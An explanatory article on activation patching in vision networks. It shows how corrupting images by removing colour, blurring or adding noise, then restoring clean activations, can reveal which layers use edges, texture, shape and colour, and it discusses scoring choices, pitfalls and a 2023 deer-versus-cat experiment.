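# Corrupting images to find which layers of a vision network handle edges, texture, shape and noise

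## How corrupting an image can show what a layer does

A vision network takes an image as a grid of pixel values and outputs an answer about it, usually the name of the main object. It computes that answer through a series of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. Training determines what each layer does by adjusting millions of numerical weights until the answers match the labels on a large set of example images. The resulting network can work without anyone knowing what a particular layer contributes. One way interpretability researchers try to find out is to corrupt an image in a chosen way so that the answer goes wrong, then restore one part of the network to the activity it had on the original image and check whether the answer recovers.

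*Activation Patching in Vision Transformers* describes a 12-layer network that recognises a deer in a colour photograph but labels it "cat" when the photograph is grey. Colour evidently mattered to the output for this image. It is harder to tell which layers used the colour, because removing it changes the numbers in all 12 layers, and many of those changes may not affect whether the output is "deer" or "cat".

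### What a layer is

A convolutional network, the standard design for image recognition through the 2010s, slides small grids of weights (filters) across the image. A filter responds strongly wherever the pixels under it match its pattern, such as a vertical step from dark to light, and its responses form a new grid. The next layer slides its own filters over these grids. A unit in an early layer therefore depends on a few neighbouring pixels, while a unit in a late layer depends on much of the image. A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs for a given image.

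The deer network is a vision transformer, a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues adapted from language models in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). It cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, or token. An image of H by W pixels with patches of P by P pixels gives HW/P² tokens, so a 224-pixel square image with 16-pixel patches gives 196. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) explains that the network uses patches because it compares every token with every other, which would take too much computation if each of the 50,176 pixels were a token. The network also adds information about each patch's position, and one extra vector, the class token, which belongs to no patch and gathers information about the whole image.

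The tokens then pass through a stack of identical-looking blocks, which is what "layer" usually means in this design. Each block has two branches. The attention branch moves information between tokens: for every token it computes a set of weights over all the tokens and brings in a weighted mix of their contents. The MLP branch (for multi-layer perceptron, a small network in its own right) processes each token separately. Neither branch overwrites what was there:

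hidden state after a block = hidden state before it + attention output + MLP output

The hidden state is the full set of token vectors at a given depth. Blocks only add to the hidden state, so colour information can pass through several blocks that don't use it.

Joseph points out in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* that a token in a typical language model draws only on the tokens before it, whereas every token in a standard vision transformer can draw on every other. After a few blocks, a token that began as a patch of the deer's flank may contain a good deal of information about the grass behind it.

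The final layer takes only the class token as input and computes a score, called a logit, for each possible answer. The network that Joseph describes has 1,000 logits, one for each category in the ImageNet photograph collection. A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the probability of "deer" also depends on the other logits. With only two classes, and logits of 4 for deer and 2 for cat, the probability of deer is 88%. If the cat logit rises to 6 and the deer logit stays at 4, the probability of deer drops to 12%, although the evidence for deer has not changed.

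### Edges, texture, shape and noise

A cue is a kind of information in an image that a network can use, such as colour. An edge, the smallest cue considered here, is a place where brightness or colour changes sharply over a short distance. A network can find one from a few pixels, without recognising the object it belongs to. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) defines two larger cues, texture and shape. Texture is repetitive pattern, rapid local variation and fine surface detail. Shape is the information in contours and spatial arrangement, both in the local form of parts, such as the curve of an ear, and in the global outline of the object.

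Cutting an image into squares and shuffling them separates outline, parts and texture fairly well. In a photograph of an animal, shuffling a few large squares destroys the outline but preserves the ears and the fur. Shuffling smaller squares destroys the ears as well but preserves the fur.

Noise is random variation in pixel values that carries no information about the scene. A layer can therefore "handle" noise only by helping to keep the network's prediction stable despite it.

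In a photograph of a zebra, the definitions overlap. Each stripe has an edge on either side, where black meets white. The stripes repeat across the flank to form a texture. They also bend around the belly and legs, which indicates shape, and the animal's outline against the grass is itself made of edges. A filter that responds to vertical steps in brightness will respond to a stripe, the side of a leg and occasionally a speck of noise.

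Burgert and colleagues used 800 ImageNet images to measure how much this overlap interferes with removing one cue at a time. Gaussian blur, which averages each pixel with its neighbours, reduced the texture score to 35% of its original value but also removed a third of the shape score. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image while preserving strong edges, kept 80% of the shape score but also 52% of the texture score. The scores themselves don't fully separate the two cues, since one of the two texture measures is local variance, which the border of a zebra stripe also raises.

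A result can depend on where one draws the line between texture and shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) showed a convolutional network a cat rendered with the skin of an elephant, and its top answer was "Indian elephant", at 63.9%. They concluded that such networks rely on texture where people rely on shape. Burgert and colleagues object that the transplanted "texture" also included colour and pieces of contour, and covered the background too. At least part of the disagreement is therefore over whether a piece of contour counts as texture. When Burgert and colleagues suppressed one cue at a time, a conventionally trained network of the same type kept 80% of its accuracy with texture suppressed, 83% with the outline broken up and only 28% with local shape broken up. These tests didn't fully isolate each cue, because the texture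 filter leaves about half of the texture in place, and a shuffle fine enough to destroy local shape also destroys the outline.

### From a repaired answer to a claim about a layer

For the deer, the reasoning goes as follows.

1. Run the network on the colour photograph and save its activations. This is the clean run.
2. Run it on the grey photograph, the corrupted run. The score for "deer" falls, and the size of the fall is the gap. With no gap there is nothing to trace.
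3. Run it on the grey photograph again, but at one chosen place overwrite the activations with those saved from the clean run. Everything after that place computes as usual from the mixture. This is the restored run.
4. See how much of the gap has closed, then repeat for other places.

This overwriting is called activation patching, or causal tracing. It is useful because the restored and corrupted runs use the same image and weights and differ only in the activations that the researcher put in, so those activations must have caused any recovery. They differ from the ones they replaced only because one photograph had colour and the other didn't. A recovery therefore shows that that part of the network carried something that depended on colour, and that the answer depended on it.

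A clean activation patched in from block 6 includes the work of the five earlier blocks, which also ran on the colour image, so the patch does not show that block 6 itself worked out the information it carries. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress this in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, and also stress that patching traces only the difference between the two inputs. In a language model, swapping "Angela Merkel is the leader of" for "Joe Biden is the leader of" will reveal the parts that deal with the person, but will miss whatever establishes that the answer should be a country. Patching between colour and grey images would likewise miss a block that recognises the deer's legs equally well in both, however much the answer depended on it.

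Failure to recover the behaviour is weaker evidence than recovery, because a later step may need two clean inputs at once, in which case restoring only one does nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore treat restoring as a test of whether a part is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. The reverse experiment, which puts corrupted activations into a clean run, tests whether a part is necessary, but it can miss two parts if either one is enough on its own.

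All of this assumes that the corruption removes the intended cue and little else. Blur clearly breaks this assumption. Greying comes closer to meeting it, but a network trained mostly on colour photographs may also do badly on a grey one because it differs from the training images, and that difference would then cause some of the gap.

The inference also assumes that the restored part behaves normally inside a damaged run, which is harder to check. The later layers receive a mix of clean and corrupted activations that perhaps no real image would produce. The rest of a network can also change its behavior when one part is damaged. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup" components in language models that stay idle until another component fails and then make up for much of the loss, about 70% of it in one study. They still recommend matched pairs of inputs over zeroing activations, partly because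 pairs tend to keep the network closer to its usual range.

### From aspirin to image encoders

The logic predates its use on networks. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, considered a drug that gives patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. To measure how much of the drug's effect runs through the aspirin, Pearl proposed withholding the drug and giving each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken under treatment. The restored run has the same form, with colour as the drug and one layer's activity as the aspirin. Pearl noted that the measurement would require testing the same person with and without treatment, which is rarely feasible, but a network can run repeatedly on the same deer image, with and without colour.

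*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers were already forcing single units on or off in image generators in the late 2010s. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues brought Pearl's framework to language models in 2020, in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*. They kept "The nurse said that" as the input, set individual neurons to the values they would take if the sentence had said "man" instead of "nurse", and measured how much the model's preference for "she" over "he" changed.

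Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used these three runs in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They gave the language model GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, and restored one hidden vector at a time. Across 1,000 facts, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the layer 15 vector for the last token of the name recovered 8.7 of those points.

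In *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) applied the procedure to BLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures. They added noise to all 577 vectors of the encoded image and asked about colours. Restoration helped mainly in the last layers. This might mean that BLIP doesn't use the picture until those layers, or only that they override the earlier ones, and Palit and colleagues leave both readings open. The experiment could not show what each layer of the image encoder does, because the layers they tested come after it.

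In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) restored one token at a time inside the encoder of CLIP, a network that scores how well a caption fits an image. Over 100 samples, they found almost no correlation (0.062) between how much a token recovered and how far its patch overlapped the object in question. Their overlap measure is strict, since a patch wholly inside a box twenty times its size scores only 0.05, but the patches of several of the strongest tokens did not touch the object at all. In larger models, the size of the effect depended on the type of corruption. For LLaVA-1.5, the strongest token recovered 95% of the gap under diffusion noise, with a wide spread between runs, and 64% under blur.

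### Disturbed, contained, used

"This layer handles colour" can mean three things, and the evidence for each is different.

Saying that a layer handles colour can mean that removing colour from the image changes the layer's activity. This is the easiest meaning to measure. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) plots how much the spread of the attention weights in each layer changes when the image is blurred or noise is added. A large change shows that the corruption affected the layer's activity, but not whether it affected anything later in the network.

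Saying that a layer handles a cue can also mean that the layer contains it. The usual test is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the layer's activations to predict, say, the colour of the object. If the probe succeeds, the information is there. Vig and colleagues used causal methods because a probe cannot show whether the network uses that information.

In the strongest sense, a layer handles a cue when its use of the cue affects the output, and only the restored run, of the three measurements, tests this. Recent work suggests that containing information is very different from using it. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) reports that middle layers in three vision-language models encode the relevant information, but transplanting their activations from one image to another changed 0 of 50 answers in one model, 0 of 44 in another, and at most 1 of 50 in the third. Samples this small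 cannot rule out a true rate of 7 to 11%, and the information might take effect only in combination with other activity that the transplant left unchanged. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in Chameleon-7B, where probes succeed throughout the network but interventions work only locally.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what probes could read from tokens and what affected the answer. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles, then compared an image of two objects with a copy that had one removed. In the middle layers, probes could read the total only poorly from the remaining object's tokens, but moving those tokens from the two-object run into the one-object run changed the answer from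 1 to 2, even though the object was identical in both images. In the final layers, probes read the count from object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but moving the tokens did not change the answer. The class token held the count from the middle layers onward but affected the answer only in the last ones. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention still draws information from the object tokens in the middle layers but no longer does so by the end, when the class token's answer is fixed.

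## Running the three passes and choosing what to restore

Each image needs one clean run, one corrupted run and one restored run for every place tested. A 12-block transformer with two branches per block has 24 such places, so 100 images take 2,600 runs. This is usually feasible. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) ran 50,000 images through a small vision network in about two minutes.

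1. Choose images that the network classifies correctly when they are intact. If it takes the colour photograph of a deer for a goat, restoring clean activity can only bring back "goat".
2. Do the clean run for each image, saving the activations at every place of interest.
3. Do the corrupted run, and set aside images whose score hardly moves.
4. Do the restored run for one place.
5. Start again from the untouched corrupted run and repeat step 4 at the next place, so that only one place is clean at a time.
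6. Turn the scores into recovery fractions, average them over the images and put an interval around each average.

If the corruption is random, as with noise, steps 3 and 4 must use the same random draw. Otherwise the difference between two draws will look like an effect of the restoration. The whole experiment also needs repeating with fresh draws, because the results can vary a lot. When Kumar S and colleagues ran the experiment ten times with diffusion noise on the vision-language model Qwen-2.5, the strongest token recovered 54% of the gap on average, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points.

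Kousar and Zia compute the interval with a bootstrap. They resample the images 2,000 times, with repeats allowed, recompute the effect each time, and take the range of the middle 95% of the results. They keep each image's scores from the different runs together, so differences in difficulty between images don't widen the interval. They also correct for the number of blocks, because with 24 blocks and a 5% threshold, about one would pass by chance even if none mattered.

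### Choosing a score

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to use the logit difference as the score. This is the right answer's logit minus a competitor's, and each part of a transformer makes a roughly additive contribution to it because each part adds to the hidden state. The probability of the right answer responds unevenly to the same amount of evidence. In a two-class network, raising the deer logit by 2 lifts the probability of "deer" from 27% to 73% if the deer logit starts 1 below the cat logit, but only from 0.2% to 1.8% if it starts 6 below.

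Probability also has a floor at zero, which can hide parts that make the right answer less likely. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) reports an example in GPT-2 small, using sentences where the model must work out which of two people receives something. One attention head (one of the parallel units inside an attention branch) was already known to reduce the model's preference for the right name. The corruption had lowered that name's average probability to 0.03, so no restoration could lower the average by more than 0.03. The head's effect of −0.022 was within the ordinary spread of the other heads, so it didn't stand out when measured by probability, though it did when measured by logit difference.

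ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the experimenter has to choose which one to use as the competitor. A natural choice is the class that wins in the corrupted run, which here is "cat". For multiple-choice questions about images, Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues subtract the mean logit of all the wrong options (*On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs*, 2026). *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses one wrong answer, and its corruption is noise on all the image tokens.

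The logit difference can also look partly recovered when a restoration has merely broken the network, because making all answers about equally likely lowers the cat logit. Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the two logits separately.

A network such as CLIP has no fixed list of classes, and Kumar S and colleagues score it by the similarity between the image's vector and the caption's. This score doesn't compare the caption with an alternative, so anything that moves the image vector closer to captions in general will raise it. It seems safer to subtract the similarity to a second caption, such as one about a cat.

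Accuracy is the crudest measure because it changes only when the top answer flips. It can also move in the opposite direction from probability. Kousar and Zia studied MambaVision, which mixes attention blocks with "Mamba" blocks that scan the tokens in sequence. When they removed the last attention block from its smallest version, the network became more confident, and the average probability of the true class rose even though accuracy fell slightly.

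### The recovery fraction

Suppose the deer-minus-cat logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run, a gap of 6. If restoring one attention branch brings it to 1, then

recovery fraction = (restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 0.5

and half of the gap has closed. A value of 0 means that the restoration changed nothing.

If another branch brings the difference to 5.2, its recovery fraction is 1.2, and the restored run favours "deer" more strongly than the intact photograph did. This is probably because some other part of the network that normally lowers the deer score is still corrupted and no longer does so. It usually doesn't mean that the branch is unusually important.

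A restored difference of −3.5 gives −0.25, so the clean activity made the answer worse. The branch may work against "deer" in the clean run too, like the head in GPT-2 small. Or its output may help only alongside other clean activity, and without it cause the later layers to produce a worse answer. Piórczyński and colleagues found that restoring early branches one at a time in the image encoder of InternVL3-2B did harm under corruptions such as blur. Kumar S and colleagues report −0.49 for the top token of SmolVLM under blur, but they choose not to rely on this result because it comes from a single run.

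The fraction is unstable when the gap is small. If one image has a gap of 6 and recovers 3, while another has a gap of 0.2 and moves the wrong way by 0.4, their fractions are 0.5 and −2, which average −0.75. Dividing the total recovery by the total gap gives 2.6/6.2, or 0.42, which describes the pair much better. Piórczyński and colleagues, who average fractions over 100 images per corruption, note that their values for brightness are noisier because brightness barely hurt the models.

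### Why restoring a whole layer locates nothing

Restoring the entire hidden state after any single block always recovers the clean output, so this experiment, though the most natural one, can't show which blocks handle the corrupted feature.

Let h be the hidden state after block *l*, with every token included. The later blocks and the final layer take h as their only input. Call everything they do to it G, so that the score is G(h). The weights are the same in all three runs, so G is too:

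- clean score = G(clean h)
- corrupted score = G(corrupted h)
- restored score = G(clean h), because the researcher has replaced all of h

The restored score therefore equals the clean score, and the recovery fraction is exactly 1. This holds for any *l*, any image and any corruption that leaves a gap. Even an untrained network with random weights would produce a full row of ones. The experiment is still useful for finding bugs, which is how Piórczyński and colleagues used it.

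Partial restorations can have the same problem. If a vision transformer's final layer takes only the class token as input, restoring that token after the last block must give 1, and restoring all the other tokens there must give 0. The design of Huang and Chang's counting network therefore guarantees that the class token controls the answer at the last depth, and only the results at earlier depths are discoveries.

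When one branch supplies most of the magnitude of a block's output, restoring that branch can amount to replacing nearly the whole hidden state. In the encoder of Ovis2-4B, restoring the last block's MLP seemed to close almost the entire gap, but Piórczyński and colleagues point out that this MLP is such a branch.

### What to restore instead

Because blocks only add to the hidden state, the damage at any depth is a sum:

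clean h − corrupted h = difference in the first encoding + differences in all attention and MLP outputs so far

Restoring the whole hidden state restores every term in the sum, while restoring one attention or MLP branch restores only that branch's term and leaves the rest corrupted. The recovery then measures the effect of that term alone, although the term still depends on what earlier blocks computed. When Piórczyński and colleagues restored single branches this way, none recovered more than about half of the gap in any of their three models, except the last MLP of Ovis2.

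Restoring only some tokens helps locate the useful activity in the image. One could restore the tokens over the deer, then an equal number over the grass. The numbers need to match because restoring more tokens of any kind tends to recover more. One could also restore a group of channels in every token. Channels are the individual numbers that make up a token's vector.

Restoring a small group of channels may have no visible effect even when the channels matter jointly. In an experiment on noisy images, Piórczyński and colleagues replaced random subsets of tokens or channels at the end of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's encoder. Recovering half of the gap took roughly a third of the tokens or 60% of the channels, and replacing fewer than about 20% of the channels recovered almost nothing. Someone who restored channels one at a time would have concluded that none of them was involved.

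A finer choice is a single direction, a fixed weighted combination of channels. If u is a direction of length 1, then for each token

restored vector = corrupted vector + [(clean vector − corrupted vector) · u] u

This changes only how far the vector extends along u. The direction might come from a linear probe, or from a search for the combination that works best. In *Interchange Interventions on Vision Models*, Bunnapradist ran such a search on a ResNet-18 trained to sort simple scenes of coloured shapes into three classes. Swapping the learned part between two images changed the label as intended 95% of the time for background colour, 76% for shape colour and 68% for shape type. Each class had its own background colour, so the network could classify scenes by that alone. Because the search selects whatever works best on the image pairs it uses, its result needs testing on other pairs.

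### Convolutional networks

In a convolutional network without skip connections, each layer's output is the only input to the next, so restoring the complete output of any layer always gives a recovery of 1. To locate anything, the experiment must restore only part of a layer's output, either some of its channels (each channel is the grid of one filter's responses) or some positions in the image.

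In a network with skip connections, such as a ResNet, a block adds its input to the output of its convolutions. The researcher can therefore restore the convolutions' output just before the addition and leave the block's input corrupted, much as with one branch of a transformer. Restoring after the addition gives a recovery of 1 again.

Some networks have longer skip connections that pass over several blocks. In these networks, the proof applies to the full set of activations passing from the earlier layers to the later ones, including those carried by skips. Restoring one layer's output while a long skip still carries corrupted activity past it is a valid test, but it tests how well the restored output can offset the corrupted activity from the skip.

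### Windows of adjacent layers

Restoring one branch often recovers only a few percent. The branch may contribute little by itself, or later blocks may still use the corrupted information that bypasses it. A common remedy is to restore the same kind of branch in several adjacent blocks at once, then slide this window through the network.

Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL, on prompts about facts, in windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers. They compared the results with the summed effects of restoring the same layers one at a time. The peak window effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak sum, respectively. They suggest that a window may block corrupted information from flowing between its layers, or that several layers may jointly compute something that none computes alone. They recommend trying single layers first and using windows only where the single-layer effects are small.

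A third possibility is that larger changes have disproportionate effects, whatever they contain. Kousar and Zia tested this with removals instead of restorations. They replaced a block's output with its average over 256 images, which shifts the hidden state. As a control, they added the same shift with its channels shuffled, so that it had the same size and entered at the same place but no longer corresponded to what the block computed. For the four pairs of attention blocks with the strongest interactions, removing both blocks did 1.44 to 2.26 times as much damage as the two separate removals added together. For the controls, which used the same shuffle in both blocks, the ratio was 1.33 to 1.69. Only one of the four pairs clearly exceeded its control, so shifts of matching size and alignment reproduced most of the apparent cooperation between neighbouring blocks. Some of the extra height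 of restoration windows probably has the same origin, though nobody in these studies checked.

Restoring a window of blocks also makes it harder to tell which block matters. Suppose block 6 of a 12-block network accounts for all the recovery. With a window of five, every window centred on blocks 4 to 8 contains block 6, so the recovery map shows a broad plateau. Neighbouring windows share four of their five blocks, so a smooth curve is weak evidence that the underlying effects are smooth.

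Windows near the ends of the network contain fewer blocks. A five-block window centred on block 1, for example, contains only blocks 1, 2 and 3. If every block recovered 0.04 and the effects added up, the map would show 0.12 at block 1, 0.16 at block 2 and 0.20 from block 3 to block 10, then fall back to 0.12 at the last block. A reader could easily take this to mean that the middle blocks matter most. Leaving out the incomplete windows avoids the problem, as does printing how many blocks each window contains.

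### Why late layers look important

Apart from a final rescaling, each logit is a weighted sum of the class token's final values. Those values are the sum of the token's initial encoding and every block's contribution, so a repair in the last block reaches the logits almost unchanged.

After we restore a clean contribution in block 2, ten more blocks run. Each computes its output from a hidden state in which that one contribution is clean and the rest are corrupted. These outputs can outweigh the restored contribution or cancel it.

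*From Edges to Depth* (2026) measured how quickly this can happen by changing a single direction in a vision transformer that encodes how far away things are. When the change was made at layer 1, only 12% of its effect remained one layer later. When it was made at layer 8, 76% remained after one layer and 18% after four. According to the study, later blocks partly recompute distance from the other channels, which the change left alone.

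A recovery map that rises in the late layers is weak evidence that those layers specialise in the cue. If the same rise appears whether the corruption removes colour, fine detail or outline, it probably reflects the layers' position in the network. An early peak is more surprising, because the effect of the restoration had to persist through every later layer.

An early layer's position can also make an intervention's effect larger. In DeiT-Small, an ordinary vision transformer, Kousar and Zia's shuffled shift lowered accuracy by 10.1 percentage points when applied in the first layer, while removing that layer's attention output lowered it by only 1.4. Some parts of a network are fragile to any unfamiliar change of a given size, which is a reason to distrust a large effect until a control of the same size has failed to produce it.

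### Restoring clean activity or inserting corrupted activity

The reverse experiment puts corrupted activity into the clean run and measures what share of the gap opens up. Inserting the whole corrupted hidden state gives exactly the corrupted score, by the same proof as before.

The two directions can give opposite results. Suppose two parts of the network work in parallel on an image of a zebra, with part A passing on information about its stripes and part B about its outline. The corruption destroys both kinds of information. The score is 1 for a confident "zebra" prediction and 0 for no confidence in "zebra".

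| How the score depends on A and B | Restore A in the corrupted run | Insert corrupted A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either one suffices | Score rises from 0 to 1 | Score stays at 1 |
| Both are needed | Score stays at 0 | Score falls from 1 to 0 |
| Each adds half | Score rises from 0 to 0.5 | Score falls from 1 to 0.5 |

The results for B are the same. Restoring finds both parts only when either one is enough on its own, and inserting finds them only when the network needs both.

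The sum of the recovery fractions roughly indicates which case applies. Here the sums are 2, 0 and 1. This works only for parts that operate in parallel. If A feeds into B, restoring B also restores what A contributes through B, so the sum can exceed 1 without any redundancy.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the serial case with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. Restoring the neuron alone brings the answer back, while restoring the head alone does not, because "Peace" is still missing. Inserting corrupted activity into either the head or the neuron breaks the answer.

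Restoration often has only a partial effect. Huang and Chang, who ran both directions, also tried an image of three objects in which the corruption removed two. Restoring the token of the remaining object raised the network's count from 1 to 2 in two of the middle layers, but never to 3. With four objects, restoring three of the tokens together never returned the count to 4. Scoring only whether the right answer returned would have shown no effect in either case.

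Removing a part is a different experiment from patching in its corrupted activity. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that how well patching a part works is in general unrelated to how much damage removing it does. The effect of patching depends on how much the part's activity differs between the two images, while the effect of removal depends on how much activity the part has. Removal can therefore reveal a block that patching between colour and grey images misses, such as the one that recognises the deer's legs.

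### How later layers compensate

The zebra example assumes that A and B don't react to each other. In practice, later parts can react to earlier ones, as the backup components in language models do. Suppose that in the clean run part A adds 3 to the deer-minus-cat score and a later part B adds nothing. On the corrupted image, A adds nothing and B adds 2. The score falls from 3 to 2, so the gap is only 1, although A added 3 in the clean run.

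Restoring A makes B inactive again and returns the score to 3, a recovery fraction of 1. Inserting corrupted A into the clean run lowers the score by 1. Both tests identify A but understate its contribution. If the researcher restores A and also holds B at its corrupted value, the score rises to 5 and the recovery fraction to 3. Holding later parts fixed like this is one way to check for compensation.

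Most of the evidence on compensation comes from language models. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found imperfect, noisy compensation across many later layers. Testing one part at a time can miss the parts that compensate. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks the heads of GPT-2 small by the damage from removing each one, and tests whether this ranking finds eight heads that earlier work had identified as backups. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ranking heads by how much their importance grew after the three main heads were removed raised the figure to 94%.

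Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that what looks like repair in a damaged model often involves no backup that switches on after a failure. They gradually weakened a signal in four language models that judged statements true or false, and measured how the contributions of later parts changed. For 68 of the 81 parts they tested, the contribution changed roughly linearly. Of these, 52 were "counterweights", which oppose the signal in the intact model and oppose it less as it weakens, so the apparent repair is a reduction in opposition that was already there.

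This would also explain some recoveries above 1, where clean activity is restored but its counterweight isn't. However, the straight line holds only for signals within the natural range. Ahmad and colleagues also chose their 81 parts for having a readable link to words such as "true" and "false", so the share of counterweights among all parts could be quite different.

Kousar and Zia provide the clearest evidence that blocks in vision networks compensate for one another. In the smallest MambaVision, removing one block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. Removing all six attention blocks lowered it by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the separate losses. For all six Mamba blocks, the loss was 3.9 points, nearly four times their sum. In controls of matching size and alignment, the combined losses were only 2.5 and 1.6 times the sum, so the content of the blocks does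 seem to matter here.

We can't tell from these totals whether the blocks hold copies of the same information or adjust to each other's absence. But the two blocks in each interacting pair were always of the same type, and seven of the nine pairs were direct neighbours. If an insertion test on single blocks finds nothing, neighbouring blocks of the same type are the first ones to try together.

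## Removing colour

A digital colour photograph stores three numbers for every pixel, for the strength of its red, green and blue light. To remove the colour, a researcher replaces them with one weighted sum. Image software often uses

grey = 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue

Green has the largest weight because the eye is most sensitive to it. The researcher then copies the grey value into all three channels, since the network's first layer has weights for three. *The Shape of Events* (2026) describes training a network on grey images made this way, with pixel values rescaled as for colour images. A patching experiment should also use the same rescaling and cropping for the clean and corrupted images, or the two runs will differ in more than colour.

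A grey copy keeps the brightness of each pixel, so it preserves most edges, most of the texture and the outline. It loses the edges between colours of equal brightness. With the weights above, a pure red of 255 and a pure green of 130 both become 76, so a red berry against leaves of that green disappears. Some software uses weights of 0.2125, 0.7154 and 0.0721, which turn the berry to 54 and the leaves to 93, so the outline remains visible.

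Converting an image to grey also removes a few edges, and the weights given to red, green and blue determine which ones. If restoring a block brings back the answer "berry", the block may have carried the redness of the berry or the border between red and green. One precaution is to run an edge detector on the colour and grey copies of each image and set aside the images that lose many edges.

### The 2023 colour-patching experiment

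The deer that became a cat comes from *Activation Patching in Vision Transformers*, a 2023 post on the blog of MIT's deep learning course. The network was a 12-block vision transformer fine-tuned (trained further) on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The experimenters ran 1,000 of the pictures in colour and in grey, then copied activity from the colour runs into the grey runs in windows of three adjacent layers. For each window, they measured how much the probability of the correct class rose above its value in the unaltered grey run, and averaged this over all the images.

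The rise was largest for windows centred on the fourth layer and on the last few layers. Restoring one layer at a time had no distinct effect. Some images differed from the average. Early layers mattered more and late layers less for the deer, and the sixth layer mattered more than the fourth for an automobile.

The post attributes the late effect to the last layers' direct connection to the output. For the fourth layer, it suggests that colour information is still readily available there and that attention has already picked out the relevant patches.

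It is unclear what the experiment restored. According to the post, it replaced the hidden states of all tokens after a layer, but that should have closed the whole gap at every depth. The rise varied, so the experiment must have restored less than that. It most likely restored the output of the attention branches, because the post also describes repeating the procedure for every attention layer.

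The result for single layers is ambiguous for the same reason. "No distinct effect" could mean that every layer had a small effect, which would be normal for single branches, or that every layer had the same effect, which whole hidden states would produce.

If the experiment did restore attention outputs, the early peak is more interesting than the late one, which may reflect only the position of its layers. The window centred on layer 4 covers layers 3 to 5, so the early peak could come from any of them or from their combination.

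Even so, the early peak may have little to do with colour. The post's explanation would fit any cue equally well, because edges and texture also enter at the input and attention also has to find the patches where they matter. To test this, one could corrupt the same images in a second way, such as with blur, and adjust its strength until the gap was about as large as for greying. A peak at layer 4 under both corruptions would suggest that the network processes image evidence in general there, while a peak only under greying would be much better evidence for colour. The experiment had no such comparison, and it used only one network, so the peak's position may also be an accident of that network's training.

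The average could also mislead by showing two peaks when no image has more than one. Suppose that restoring layer 4 raises the probability by 0.3 for half the images and does nothing for the rest, while restoring the last layer raises it by 0.3 for only the other half. The average is then 0.15 at both layers. The deer and the automobile show that images differ, so it would help to plot a separate map for each of the ten classes, or at least to count how many images peak at each layer.

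The post makes several proposals for further work:

- adding noise to the encoded image, in varying amounts, to find out which layers matter in general and to get larger and more definite effects
- blurring the image to study edge detection
- using silhouettes and image segmentation (dividing an image into its objects and background) to study texture and pattern
- trying other window sizes, larger networks and other datasets.

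The noise experiment would provide the missing second corruption if it used the same images and restored the same parts of the network. The proposals for blur and silhouettes depend more on what else those corruptions remove.

### When greying barely hurts

The deer may make grey images seem harder for vision networks than they generally are. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) tested three networks that were well known at the time. Removing colour lowered accuracy by 7.72 percentage points for AlexNet, 3.79 for VGG-16 and 2.90 for GoogLeNet, an average of 4.81. Three human observers lost 1.88 points on average, which was not a significant change.

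Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, found a much larger loss of accuracy in a similar network, VGG-M. Its error rate on a subset of ImageNet rose from 27.50% in colour to 51.12% in grey.

The tasks differed as well as the networks. Geirhos and colleagues sorted the answers into 16 broad categories such as dog, bird and car, whereas Rafegas and colleagues required the exact class out of 1,000. ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog, so if greying makes a network mistake one breed for another, that is an error with 1,000 classes but not with 16. Colour probably matters more for such fine distinctions than for telling a dog from a car. Greying is therefore more likely to produce a large gap if the task requires fine distinctions, or if the score compares the logit of the right breed with that of a similar one.

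Training can change the gap even more than the task does. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) tested models that control a robot from camera images, on three sets of tasks. The ordinary model's success rate fell to near zero on grey images. A second model, whose training included simple artificial changes to the images to prepare it for different lighting, succeeded about 90% of the time on one set of tasks with both grey and colour images. According to the study, these tasks seldom require telling apart objects of the same shape by colour, so the second model could learn to ignore colour.

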